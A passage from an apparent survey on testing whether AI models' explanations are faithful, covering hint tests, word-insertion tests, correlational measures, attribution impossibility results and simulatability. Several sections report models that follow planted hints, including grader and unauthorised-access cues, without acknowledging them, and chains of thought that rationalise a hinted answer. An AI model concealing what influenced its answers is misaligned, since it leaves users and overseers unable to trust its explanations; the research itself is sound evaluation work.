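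The researchers then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. On a scale from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"), the median rating for a classifier that relied on a planted feature was 4 among people who saw only its predictions. It was 3 among people who also saw SmoothGrad maps, whether or not the researchers had warned them about such features. The maps made people more doubtful, but not enough to reject the model. The only group that rejected it, with a median rating of 2, had received the warning and seen explanations from TCAV, a method that measures how much a model depends on a concept the user names in advance.

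*Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020) had found something similar with a model that learned to associate birds with sky and dogs with bamboo forest. Users rejected models with other faults but did not convincingly reject this one. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022), however, argues that some explanation methods may reveal planted features that the user does not know about.

### Inserted words

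With a language model, an evaluator can plant the cause in the prompt instead of the training data. This takes much less compute and tests the model as it is. But it only covers causes that fit into a prompt, not habits the model picked up in training.

Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues (2023), in *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations*, planted causes by inserting words into the input. In one example, a model read about a man in a black suit playing an instrument and had to judge the statement "A tall person in a suit". It answered "neutral", because the text does not give the man's height. When the researchers changed the statement to "A tall person in a blue suit", the answer became "contradiction". The new explanation was "A man is not a tall person", which does not mention the colour.

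For each test example, the researchers tried inserting words proposed by a second model and random adjectives and adverbs, each in several positions. They counted the example as a failure if any insertion changed the answer without appearing in the explanation. They tested four versions of a model built on T5. The highest failure rates were 37% on sentence pairs like the one above, 52% on a task of spotting which of two sentences defies common sense, and 59% on common-sense questions. More attempts would have found more failures, and Atanasova and colleagues warn against reading these figures as an overall rate of unfaithfulness. They also say an insertion might change the answer indirectly, by making the model give more weight to other words, but they expect this to be rare.

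T5 is small by today's standards, and it had learned to imitate human-written explanations, so the percentages are now mainly of historical interest, but evaluators still use the design.

### Hints in the prompt

A hint is an inserted cue that points to one particular answer. Turpin and colleagues introduced the test in 2023, in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They added cues such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert, and found that the cues swayed models that never mentioned them in their chains of thought. Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, applied six kinds of hint to models trained to reason at length. According to Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, they found that when a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning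 Models More Faithful?* (2025) reports that even the best of seven ordinary chat models of that period rarely mentioned the cue. Reasoning models mentioned it more often, though how often varied widely between cues.

Young repeated the test with 12 reasoning models whose weights are public. Each model answered 498 multiple-choice questions without a hint and then with each of six hints, all pointing to the same wrong answer. One hint only reordered the options, and Young left it out of the main analysis because it rarely had an effect. The other five changed the model's answer to the suggested one in 10,276 cases.

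Young measured acknowledgement in two ways. In the first, Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the reasoning depended on the hint. In the second, a chain of reasoning counted as acknowledging the hint if it contained a telltale keyword, such as a reference to what the professor believes, and a panel of three other models judged the remaining chains.

| Hint | What the prompt said | Acknowledged, Sonnet (%) | Acknowledged, keywords and panel (%) |
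|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5 | 68.6 |
| Sycophancy | A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 53.9 | 97.3 |
| Metadata | Tags around the question contain an answer key | 69.9 | 60.4 |
| Grader | The automatic grading system expects this answer | 77.7 | 80.6 |
| Unethical | Someone obtained this answer by unauthorised access | 79.4 | 88.4 |

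The professor's hint ranks second to last when Sonnet is the judge and first by the second method, which looks for keywords. This is probably because models often mention the professor without giving the opinion as a reason for their answer. For example, a chain of thought might note that a professor favours B, work through the chemistry and conclude B. Sonnet could reasonably judge that this reasoning did not depend on the hint, but the keyword "professor" was enough for the second method. An evaluator has to decide in advance whether a mention counts as acknowledgement or the hint must be given as a reason, because this choice can matter more than the choice of model. Qwen3.5-27B scored 68.3% with Sonnet as the judge and 98.9% with the keyword method.

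By Sonnet's judgements, the overall acknowledgement rate was 69.7%, and individual models ranged from 39.7% (Seed-1.6-Flash) to 89.9% (DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale). Model size explained almost none of the variation. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, nearly twice the 39% from the year before. Young does not claim that the model became more honest, since the new hints were more explicit, the judge applied a broader standard, and the company serving the model may have updated it. An acknowledgement rate therefore means little without the wording of the hint and the instructions to the judge. Young also ran each question only once without a hint, so a few answers may have changed by chance.

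A keyword count found words related to the hint in the models' reasoning in about 87.5% of cases, but in the final response, which is the part most users read, in only about 28.6%. For GPT-OSS-120B the figures were 93.0% and 0.0%. Young suggests that the models suppress the acknowledgement. However, the prompt asked them to select one option, and a short reply has little room for reasons, which may explain part of the difference.

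### Hints that arrive through a tool

In these tests the hint was part of the question. Models that work as agents also use software tools to retrieve emails, notes and web pages, any of which can influence an answer. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) compared hints in the question with hints in retrieved material across 15 models with public weights, the largest with 1.6 trillion parameters.

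Their cues revealed something about the user, such as whether the user was liberal or conservative, and the tasks invited the model to take a side. One task concerned a county board's vote on resettling Afghan refugees. The cue either summarized the user's views explicitly or gave raw material, such as emails or a browsing history, from which the model had to infer them. The researchers put the same text either in the user's message or in the result of a tool call they had written into the conversation.

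Gema and colleagues did not count a chain of thought as open for merely mentioning the user's preference; it had to record a decision to tailor the answer to that preference. Among answers that matched the preference, all 15 models recorded this decision less often when the cue came from a tool than when it came from the user, and less often when they had to infer the preference than when they read a summary. The difference between the two routes ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B.

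The researchers also calculated how often the influence went unrecorded, out of all the cases with a cue:

unrecorded influence = (share of answers that follow the cue) × (1 − share of those that record the decision)

The share of all cases in which a model follows the cue without saying so can rank models differently from the rate of acknowledgement. Suppose one model follows the cue in 50% of cases and says so in 60% of those, while another follows it in 10% and says so in 20% of those. The first has the higher rate of acknowledgement, but it follows the cue without saying so in 20% of all cases, compared with 8% for the second. In the experiment, this share was higher for tool results than for user messages on every model.

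Instructions helped only a little. Asking models to attribute information to its source narrowed the difference between the routes for seven of the 15 models, in some cases because they mentioned cues from the user less often. Telling models that someone would monitor their reasoning changed the difference by at most 7 points.

One weakness is that an answer can match the user's preference by coincidence. Each task had two sides, and the answers matched the cued side in only 43% to 58% of cases, depending on the condition. The researchers limited the problem by using only tasks where the model had taken no firm position without a cue. But if models ignored tool results more often than user messages, more of the matches in the tool condition would be coincidences, with no influence for the chain of thought to mention. This could explain part of the difference between the routes.

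### Why counting mentions is not enough

An explanation that repeats the whole prompt would pass every test based on mentions, because it includes every inserted word and hint, but it would not show which parts of the prompt mattered. Siegel, Camburu and colleagues (2024), in *The Probabilities Also Matter*, pointed out this flaw in the insertion test. A useful explanation has to mention influential words more often than words that had no influence. Saliency maps that highlighted the hospital tag for every network failed for the same reason.

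Their alternative, the Correlational Counterfactual Test (CCT), records two things for each insertion. One is whether the explanation mentions the inserted word. The other is how far the word shifted the model's probabilities, measured by the total variation distance:

TVD = ½ Σ |P(x) − Q(x)|

P(x) and Q(x) are the probabilities of answer x before and after the insertion. The score is the correlation, over many insertions, between the size of the shift and whether the explanation mentions the inserted word. It rises when explanations mention the words that cause large shifts and leave out those that cause small ones. In one example, a text described a carriage "pulled by four horses", and Llama 2 70B had to judge the statement "The horses are scrawny". Changing the text to "four joyous horses" shifted the probabilities by 0.7, and the model explained that the horses "are joyous, so they are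 not scrawny".

The two scores can disagree about which explanations are better. When Llama 2 70B explained its answers, it left out 24.1% of the insertions that had changed the answer on common-sense questions, and 29.3% on sentence pairs. The explanations for the common-sense questions did better on that score, but their correlation was lower, at 0.083 compared with 0.411 for the sentence pairs. They were long and repeated much of the input, so they mentioned most inserted words whether or not those words had any effect.

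### A worked example

The CCT needs the model's probabilities, which companies often withhold. Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025), in *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale on the Faithfulness of LLM Self-Explanations*, proposed a simpler version, the phi-CCT, which only records whether the answer changed. Suppose an evaluator inserts a word into each of 400 prompts and gets these results:

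| | Word mentioned | Word not mentioned | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision changed | 24 | 36 | 60 |
| Decision unchanged | 51 | 289 | 340 |
| Total | 75 | 325 | 400 |

The phi coefficient is the correlation between two yes-or-no quantities:

φ = (24 × 289 − 36 × 51) / √(60 × 340 × 75 × 325) = 5,100 / 22,299 ≈ 0.23

The explanations mention the word in 40% of the cases where it changed the decision and in 15% of the cases where it did not. A mention is therefore weak evidence that the word mattered, because 51 of the 75 explanations that mention it come from cases where the decision stayed the same.

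Suppose another model also mentions the word in 24 of the 60 changed cases, but in 136 of the 340 unchanged ones. An insertion test that counts only the changed cases would give both models 40%. The second model mentions the word 40% of the time regardless of its effect, so φ is zero. For a model that repeats every prompt in full, φ is undefined because the mentions never vary. Siegel and colleagues prove that the simple mention rate can reach its maximum even when mentions are unrelated to influence, while the phi-CCT cannot then rise above zero.

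Most hint tests report only the top row of this table. They discard the cases where the hint did not change the answer, so a model that mentioned every hint, whether or not it had an effect, would get a perfect score. Young uses a judge who looks for dependence on the hint, which offers some protection, but counting how often explanations attribute the answer to a hint that had no effect would test for this directly.

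The correlation also has a weakness: it depends on how often the insertions change the decision. With the two mention rates held at 40% and 15%, φ is 0.28 if half of the insertions change the decision but 0.07 if only 1% do, although the explanations are equally informative about any given word. Effective insertions are rare in practice. In one of Siegel and colleagues' datasets, only 1.4% of them changed the answers of Qwen 2.5 72B. When so few words matter, mentioning a word that had no effect lowers the score much more than omitting one that did, so short explanations look more faithful than long ones.

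For this reason they also proposed the F-AUROC. The evaluator asks for explanations at five levels of detail, from very concise to very comprehensive, and for each level plots the mention rate for words that changed the decision against the rate for words that did not. The F-AUROC is the area under the outer boundary of these points. It ranges from 0.5 for uninformative explanations to 1 for perfect ones. The example above has only one point, so its area is 0.625 however many of the insertions changed the decision.

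Siegel and colleagues applied these measures to 75 models from 13 families, all from 2025 or earlier. Within each family, larger models gave more faithful explanations on average. But even large models' explanations left out causes that no person would have suspected. Given a text about a man sweeping the ground while someone entered a building, Qwen 2.5 72B assigned a probability close to 100% to the answer that the text left open whether the man was outdoors. When the researchers changed "building" to "greyish building", the model assigned 93.8% to the answer that he was outdoors. Its explanation cited the sweeping but not the colour.

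The tasks required common sense, where the real reason for an answer is usually also a respectable one. Siegel and colleagues warn that the trend may not hold where a model has an incentive to conceal its reasons. They also counted a mention whenever the word appeared, so an explanation made up of a few well-chosen adjectives could have scored well. This weakness matters more now that *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* uses the four cells of such a table as a training signal.

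### Incomplete or unfaithful?

In the most direct challenge to hint tests, Zaman and Srivastava argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (December 2025) that a chain of thought can be faithful without mentioning the hint. In their view, hint tests wrongly classify incomplete explanations as unfaithful. An incomplete explanation leaves out some of the factors behind an answer but is accurate about those it gives, whereas an unfaithful one gives reasons that did not produce the answer. A model's computation is spread over a vast number of simultaneous operations, so an explanation a few paragraphs long must leave out most of them.

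The first experiments reproduced the usual result with three models of 3 to 8 billion parameters, three sets of questions and three hints. One hint was a Stanford professor's opinion, and another was an answer key in metadata tags. The third used black squares to mark the correct options in some worked examples and the suggested option in the question itself. When a hint changed the answer, about 80% or more of the chains of thought didn't mention it, and with the metadata and the squares, nearly all of them left it out. Two larger models mentioned the hints somewhat more often in some tests. For example, Qwen-3-32B left out the professor's opinion in 55 of 84 cases on one set of science questions.

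These rates depend on another language model, which judged whether each chain acknowledged the hint. On 100 hand-labelled chains, the judge agreed with the researchers 80% of the time, but its precision was 36% and its recall 31%. Those figures imply that the researchers found about 16 acknowledgements and the judge about 14, and that only 5 were the same. The judge's overall rate was therefore about right, but its verdicts on individual chains were unreliable. Zaman and Srivastava repeated their later analyses using only chains with no hint-related words, and the conclusions held.

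They then ran other tests on the chains that had failed. With the professor's hint on easy science questions, replacing the chain with dots changed Llama-3.2-3B's answer in 61 of 158 cases, and making the model unlearn a reasoning step changed it in 54 of the 83 cases where that test applied. Results varied widely by model. For gemma-3-4b on another set of questions, no chain passed either test.

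Passing these tests shows only that the answer depended on the reasoning, which Siegel and colleagues called *causal* faithfulness in 2024. The hint test concerns what they called *explanatory* faithfulness, whether the text reflects how the model decided. In the thyroid diagnoses, the reasoning had causal faithfulness but not explanatory faithfulness, so these results don't contradict those of the hint test.

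### Sampling more explanations

The next experiment addressed incompleteness directly. If a model leaves out the hint only because it has to be selective, it should mention the hint in some of its other attempts. The researchers drew 128 chains per question and estimated the probability that at least one of k chains would acknowledge the hint:

faithful@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here n is the number of chains that reached the suggested answer, c is the number of those that acknowledged the hint, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k chains from n. With the professor's hint, the average for gemma-3-4b was close to 0.9 at k = 16, while the other two small models stayed below 0.5. With metadata and black squares, more samples made little difference for most models, though Qwen-3-32B improved with all three hints.

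Zaman and Srivastava interpret the rising curves as a sign of incompleteness and the flat ones as a sign of real unfaithfulness. But the measure rises steeply even when mentions are rare. If 10 of 100 chains acknowledge the hint, faithful@16 is already 0.84, yet a reader who sees one chain has a 90% chance of seeing no mention of the hint. A curve can be flat simply because mentions are even rarer. The hints could therefore differ only in degree, with models mentioning professors occasionally and metadata almost never.

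The paper also attributes much of the apparent unfaithfulness to tight limits on length. The experiment did not test this, because the researchers sampled more chains instead of longer ones. That was reasonable, since a model may stop early anyway and forcing it to continue could produce unnatural text. But Young's data offer little evidence that longer reasoning is more complete. OLMo-3-7B-Think wrote the longest chains, with a median of 3,818 tokens, and acknowledged 56.9% of hints, while GPT-OSS-120B acknowledged 84.9% with a median of 951 tokens.

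### How an unmentioned hint affects the reasoning

A hint can change the answer directly, or it can change the reasoning, which then changes the answer. Zaman and Srivastava separated the two routes by mixing prompts and chains. Let p(prompt, chain) be the probability of the suggested answer, x the plain prompt, x_h the prompt with the hint, and c and c_h the chains that the model wrote for each. Then

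direct effect = p(x_h, c) − p(x, c)

indirect effect = p(x, c_h) − p(x, c)

Suppose the suggested answer has a probability of 0.10 with the plain prompt and the chain written for that prompt. If adding the hint while keeping that chain raises the probability to 0.30, the direct effect is 0.20. If keeping the plain prompt but swapping in the chain written with the hint raises it from 0.10 to 0.45, the indirect effect is 0.35.

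The researchers used only chains that did not mention the hint. With the professor's hint, the indirect effect was clearly above zero for all three small models on all three sets of questions. The direct effect was generally larger for metadata, which gives the answer away, and the indirect effect was larger for black squares. So these chains often influenced the answer, rather than just being added after the model had settled on one.

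In the paper's examples, the hint led the model to include false statements in some chains. In another, the model reinterpreted an "electrical path" as a physical path that had to stay clear, which let it reach the suggested answer. That reasoning may well have helped produce the answer, but the model adopted it because of the hint. Calling the chain incomplete is accurate but understates the problem, because a reader would take the strange interpretation for an honest mistake.

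### The omission an auditor cares about

Every explanation leaves things out, so whether an omission is tolerable depends on what is missing. In a hint test, the missing factor is one that changed the model's answer. Suppose a bank's model recommends a loan, and the file contains a note that the applicant is a friend of the branch manager. The explanation cites a steady income and a good repayment record. Both are true, and the model took both into account, but it would have refused the loan without the note. By Zaman and Srivastava's definition, this explanation may be merely incomplete, yet an auditor who relied on it would approve a decision that depended on favoritism, which audits are meant to catch.

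Brevity is a weak excuse for leaving out the friendship, because mentioning it takes half a sentence. Zaman and Srivastava object that hint tests impose the evaluator's view of which factors deserve a mention. That objection is fair for a trivial cue, but weaker when the factor reversed the decision, particularly if it should have had no bearing on it.

Their distinction is more useful for deciding what to do with an explanation that has failed. If the explanation is only incomplete, the auditor can keep the reasons it gives and look for the missing ones, for instance by sampling the model's reasoning many times and checking any new reason that appears even once. With gemma-3-4b, 16 samples would usually have been enough to find the professor's hint, but the same search would have found almost no mention of the answer key in the metadata.

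## Using the explanation to predict the model's behaviour

A planted hint tests one cause at a time, but an explanation also implies what the model would do with many other inputs. For example, if "superb" is the main reason for a positive rating, the rating should fall when a duller adjective replaces it. An evaluator can derive such predictions from the explanation, run the model on the changed inputs and check how many predictions are correct.

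### Infidelity

For a feature attribution, the prediction is simple arithmetic, because removing several words should change the output by the sum of their scores. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, defined the infidelity of an attribution as the average squared gap between the change it predicts and the change the model shows:

INFD(Φ, f, x) = E[(IᵀΦ(f, x) − (f(x) − f(x − I)))²]

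Here f is the model, x is the input and Φ(f, x) is the list of scores. I is the perturbation, the amount subtracted from each feature, and E is the average over the evaluator's chosen perturbations. IᵀΦ multiplies each score by the change in its feature and adds up the results. If each feature is a word that is present or missing, IᵀΦ is the sum of the removed words' scores. Lower values of the whole expression are better.

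In the earlier illustration of deletion tests, the model gave the running example a probability of 0.90, and deleting "superb" lowered it to 0.35. Suppose that deleting only "thin" raises the probability to 0.97, that deleting both words lowers it to 0.50, and that an attribution scores "superb" at +0.6 and "thin" at −0.3.

| Words removed | Predicted fall | Actual fall | Squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|
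| "superb" | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.0025 |
| "thin" | −0.30 | −0.07 | 0.0529 |
| Both | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.0100 |

The mean is about 0.022. Most of it comes from "thin", because the attribution gives that word a harmful effect more than four times as large as the one measured by removing it. Comprehensiveness would not have revealed this, since it is higher when the probability falls further, whatever the size of the scores.

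### The choice of perturbations

Two other attributions of the same prediction have lower infidelity. One scores each word by the effect of deleting only that word, and the other uses Shapley values, the basis of SHAP.

| Attribution | "superb" | "thin" | Infidelity, one word removed | Infidelity, both removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | +0.60 | −0.30 | 0.0277 | 0.0100 |
| Single deletions | +0.55 | −0.07 | 0 | 0.0064 |
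| Shapley values | +0.51 | −0.11 | 0.0016 | 0 |

Single deletions score better than Shapley values if the evaluator removes one word at a time, and worse if the evaluator removes both words, even though the model and the two methods stay the same.

Yeh and colleagues proved that this is a general pattern. If the evaluator makes tiny changes to one feature at a time, the best possible attribution is the gradient. If the evaluator sets one feature at a time to zero, the best is the method that scores features by single deletions. If the evaluator removes random groups of features with a certain weighting, the best is the Shapley value. A method can therefore score best because the evaluator chose the perturbations it was built on. Evaluators should instead choose perturbations based on the questions that users will ask. For images, Yeh and colleagues suggest removing square patches instead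 of scattered pixels.

### What the scores cannot settle

Users often want to know something simpler than how much the output would change, such as whether raising a feature would raise the output, or whether the feature matters at all. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved that SHAP and integrated gradients can do no better than random guessing on either question.

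The main theorem covers every feature attribution method that is complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output and the model's average output on the baseline. It is linear if, when a model adds up a separate function of each feature, each feature's score depends only on that feature's function.

For example, suppose two loan models use income as their only feature, and both give an approval probability of 0.2 at a baseline income of 0 and 0.7 at the applicant's income of 1 on the same scale. In the first model, the probability rises steadily with income. In the second, it climbs to 0.9 at an income of 0.8, then falls steadily, even beyond 1. Completeness gives income a score of +0.5 in both models, but a small raise would increase the applicant's chance of approval in the first and reduce it in the second.

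The theorem needs two assumptions. The baseline must include inputs outside the neighbourhood that the user is asking about, and the class of possible models must be rich enough to combine the behaviour in question inside that neighbourhood with simple piecewise linear behaviour outside it. Neural networks of moderate size normally meet the second condition. For any behaviour near the input and any score, there is then a model that has both. It follows that every test based only on the scores satisfies

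specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Sensitivity is how often the test detects a behaviour that is present, and specificity is how often it correctly reports that the behaviour is absent. Each is calculated for the model that makes it lowest. Tossing a coin and ignoring the model would do as well as the test.

This is a worst-case result, so the methods could still do better on networks trained on real data. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this on five sets of tabular data and three sets of images, varying one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to chance in almost every experiment. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME, which the theorem does not cover, sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but no method did well on the images.

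*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) extended the argument to more kinds of explanation. It calls an explanation informative if it rules out some of the predictions the model might otherwise have made on other inputs. Gradients are uninformative if the model could be any differentiable function, and SHAP is uninformative if it could be any decision tree. Gradients become informative if the user already knows that the function is smooth enough, and SHAP does if the user already knows that the tree is shallow. An attribution is therefore useful when combined with some guarantee that the model is simple, which users of large neural networks rarely have.

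Bilodeau and colleagues recommend choosing a precise question and querying the model directly. For a model whose output cannot change too steeply, they calculate that about 20,000 queries would be enough to detect sensitivity to a group of ten features more than 90% of the time, with no false alarms.

### Why prose needs a reader

These theorems do not apply directly to self-explanations. A self-explanation such as "The praise for the acting outweighs the complaint about the plot" contains no scores, so it cannot satisfy completeness or linearity. The proof also assumes features that can take many values, while a word is either present or absent. But the underlying difficulty remains, because many different models could produce that sentence, just as many can receive the same score. Günther and colleagues' results also cover anchors, which are rules such as "if income is above this level,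 the answer is nearly always yes". Anchors are closer to prose than scores are, and they too are uninformative about unrestricted decision trees.

A prose explanation also lets readers use their understanding of language to predict the model's behaviour. A reader would infer from the word "outweighs" that fainter praise should bring a lower rating. To do so, the reader must know what fainter praise looks like and assume that the model treats such words much as people do. Like knowing that a tree is shallow, this assumption narrows down the possible models, but it may be wrong.

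The counterpart of infidelity for prose explanations therefore needs an observer, either a person or another language model, to make the predictions. Simulatability measures how much better the observer predicts the model's outputs with its explanations than without them.

### Explanations that give away the answer

In the simplest version of the test, the observer predicts the output that the explanation is about. An explanation that begins "The review is positive because" makes this trivial, whatever reason follows. Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020) called this leakage in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*. They found that explanations written by people gave away the answer about 85% of the time for common-sense questions and about 97% of the time for pairs of sentences.

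Their remedy was to split the explanations into two groups. An explanation counts as leaking if the observer can name the model's output from the explanation alone, without the input. Within each group, they calculated how much the explanation improved predictions made from the input, then gave the two groups equal weight:

LAS = ½ (LAS₀ + LAS₁)

LAS₁ is the average improvement for leaking explanations, and LAS₀ is the average for the rest. Suppose 90 of 100 explanations leak, and they raise the number of correct predictions in that group from 60 to 88. In the other ten cases, the number falls from 5 to 4. The plain improvement across all 100 cases is 0.27. But LAS₁ is 28/90, or 0.31, and LAS₀ is −0.10, so the adjusted score, which is the mean of the two, is about 0.11.

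Hase and colleagues do not treat leakage as a fault, since a good explanation often makes the answer obvious. But with their adjustment, when 97% of explanations leak, the remaining 3% determine half of the score, and they may not be representative.

### Predicting answers to related questions

Asking the observer about a different input largely avoids the problem. Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, called this counterfactual simulatability. If a model answers that eagles can fly because all birds can fly, the observer should expect it to say that penguins can fly too. The observer is predicting the model's answer, so it doesn't matter whether penguins can actually fly.

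In one of their examples, GPT-4 answered that a BLT would be hard to find in Casablanca, explaining that Morocco is a mostly Muslim country where people do not commonly eat pork. A reader would expect the same answer about pork belly, but GPT-4 answered that it was not hard to find. The explanation was coherent and factually sound, but it misled readers about how GPT-4 would behave.

A language model wrote up to ten related questions for each explanation, and the researchers discarded those on which the explanation had no bearing. They then calculated

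precision = (1/|C*|) Σ 1[h(x′) = o(x′)]

where C* is the set of remaining questions, h(x′) is the answer the reader inferred for question x′, and o(x′) is the model's actual answer. A second measure, generality, is higher when the remaining questions are more varied, since an explanation that covers only near-copies of the original question is of little use.

On yes-or-no questions that needed several steps of reasoning, precision was about 77% for GPT-3.5 and 81% to 84% for GPT-4. Precision had almost no correlation with how plausible people found the explanations (0.01 to 0.02, compared with 0.38 between two people's plausibility ratings). Training a model to write explanations that people like may therefore not improve precision.

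Readers disagreed about what an explanation implied. For example, one model answered that a monkey would not outlive a human, and its explanation compared their average lifespans. Some readers thought this showed how the model would answer "Can turtles outlive sharks?", while others thought it implied nothing about turtles. Chen and colleagues therefore asked readers to judge whether the explanation logically entailed an answer, using common sense to fill gaps. Agreement was still only moderate on these questions, and it was lower on a task about which of two replies people would prefer.

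Precision also has no baseline. A reader who saw only the model's first answer might have predicted many of the others correctly, so the explanation could have contributed a lot to a precision of 80%, or nothing.

### Attributions and prose on the same test

Because attributions can be put into words, they can be compared directly with self-explanations on simulatability. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, used 1,204 pairs of questions about the same Wikipedia passages. An observer, GPT-5-mini, received a model's answer to the first question and predicted that model's answer to the second, with and without an explanation. The table gives the gain in exactly correct predictions, in percentage points.

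| Explanation | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | 24.0 | 18.4 | 22.3 |
| Sentence with the highest attribution | 16.9 | 9.9 | 14.7 |
| Post-hoc explanation | 3.2 | 2.8 | 4.5 |
| Attribution rewritten as fluent prose | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.4 |
| Word with the highest attribution | −0.3 | −1.1 | 0.6 |

A stiff template that quoted the most important sentence helped the observer far more than the model's own post-hoc explanation did. Fluent wording gave the observer no extra help, and single words did not help without their context.

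The large gain from chains of thought came mostly from information that applied to any model reading the passage, not just the one that produced the reasoning. When Hong and Roth gave the observer Llama's reasoning and asked it to predict the other two models, the average gain was still 18.2 points, about three quarters of the 24.0-point gain for Llama itself.

The advantage of chains of thought does not hold in every study either. Chen and colleagues found no clear difference between chains of thought and post-hoc explanations. Mayne and colleagues found that the explanations Qwen 3 models wrote for users were more informative than the models' reasoning, which was more than five times as long. In a second test, Hong and Roth trained a small model on the explanations and checked how well it imitated the larger one. The results of their two tests agreed best for chains of thought, but were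 weakly or even negatively correlated for attributions.

### How much self-explanations improve predictions

Mayne and colleagues made the most extensive measurement, testing models that included members of the GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families. They took 1,000 pairs of related cases from each of seven datasets. Six contained records of real or simulated people, with questions such as whether a patient had heart disease or an employee was likely to resign. In the seventh, Moral Machines, the question was whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should spare.

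For each pair, five language models acted as observers and predicted a model's answer to the second case from its answer to the first, with and without its explanation. If A is the observers' accuracy, the normalised simulatability gain is

NSG = (A_with − A_without) / (1 − A_without)

This share of the possible improvement ranged from 11% to 37% across the 18 models. For GPT-5.2, accuracy rose from 72.5% to 82.05%, so NSG = 9.55 / 27.5, or about 35%. An NSG of zero means the explanations did not help, and a negative NSG means they made predictions worse.

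| Model | Accuracy without explanation (%) | Accuracy with explanation (%) | NSG (%) | All five observers wrong (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7 | 69.5 | 11.0 | 15.1 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 71.2 | 81.4 | 35.6 | 7.4 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 71.0 | 81.1 | 34.9 | 6.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5 | 82.1 | 34.7 | 7.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0 | 81.4 | 28.4 | 6.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.6 | 79.7 | 28.4 | 7.8 |

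The NSG rose steadily with model size in the Qwen 3 family but not in the proprietary models. Even a perfect observer could not reach 100%, because models sometimes answer the same question differently on different runs. Mayne and colleagues put the maximum at about 78% for Qwen 3 32B and 91% for Gemma 3 27B, so inconsistency explains only part of the shortfall.

### Self-written and outsider-written explanations

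Mayne and colleagues compared the model's own explanations with explanations by models from other families that had given the same answer. This comparison indicates how much of the gain depends on self-knowledge.

| Model family | NSG, own explanation (%) | NSG, another model's explanation (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2 | 31.2 |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0 | 33.2 |
| GPT-5 | 35.9 | 31.7 |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2 | 28.0 |
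| Gemini 3 | 32.9 | 30.2 |

Outsiders' explanations produced between 88% and 95% of the gain that the models' own explanations did, so most of what the observers learned required no self-knowledge, much as the edge detector worked without a model.

The remaining few points can still matter in a particular case. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would leave. GPT-5.2 stressed the employee's short time at the company, while Sonnet cited low pay, a junior position, age and education. In the related case, the employee had been there longer and had more education. All five observers predicted each model's answer correctly from that model's own explanation, and incorrectly when the researchers swapped the two explanations.

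*Would this change your answer?* trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to predict how edits to a prompt would change their own behaviour, and also trained each to predict the other's. It found no advantage for self-knowledge, as the outsider predicted just as well as the model itself. The two results are compatible, because these outsiders were trained on many examples of the other model's behaviour, while those in Mayne and colleagues' experiment knew only a single answer. Self-knowledge may help mainly when an outsider has little evidence.

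### The score depends on the observer

The gain in accuracy depends on the observer as well as the explanation. With Qwen 3 32B as the observer, explanations raised accuracy from 65.0% to 76.9%. With Gemini 3 Flash, on a smaller sample, they raised it from 79.4% to 84.2%. The corresponding NSGs are 34% and 23%, a difference as large as many of those between the models under test.

Part of the reason is that the weaker observers predicted change too often. When a model's answer had stayed the same, Qwen 3 32B wrongly predicted a different one 39% of the time, and explanations reduced this to 20%. Gemini 3 Flash made this mistake only 17% of the time without explanations. Some of the measured gain therefore comes from correcting an observer's tendency to predict change too often, which an outsider's explanation might do almost as well.

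The five observers largely agreed on which models had the more informative explanations, so rankings are more reliable than the percentages. But using a stronger observer can reverse a conclusion. *Would this change your answer?* trained models to write open explanations of their own behaviour. These explanations helped weak observers but misled strong ones, because they contained confident, specific predictions that were often wrong.

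Results with language models as observers may not carry over to people. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) tested both, which is the obvious check when the explanations are meant for people. A faithful explanation can also fail a prediction test because nobody can use it. Chen and colleagues give the extreme example of a model's weights, which describe the model perfectly but don't help a human reader predict its behaviour.

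### Predicting behaviour without describing its cause

Suppose again that the film-review model has learned to rate short reviews containing "but" as positive, and that it explains its ratings by citing praise for the acting. If most such reviews in the test praise something after the "but", an observer who believes the explanation will predict nearly every rating correctly. Only a review with one feature and not the other, such as "The plot is thin, but the acting is worse", would show that the explanation is wrong.

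The choice of related questions therefore matters as much here as the choice of perturbations did for infidelity. Mayne and colleagues used existing records because artificial edits can produce nonsense, such as a senior executive on an entry-level salary. However, real records lack many of the unusual combinations that would separate one cause from another. Letting two features differ allows a test of how they interact, but makes it harder to tell which one changed the answer.

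Questions that differ too much from the original create another problem. In an example from Mayne and colleagues, a model compares weights to decide that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea. To predict whether it would also answer that a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill, an observer needs to know what weight the model assigns to a dollar bill, so a wrong prediction would not be evidence against the explanation.

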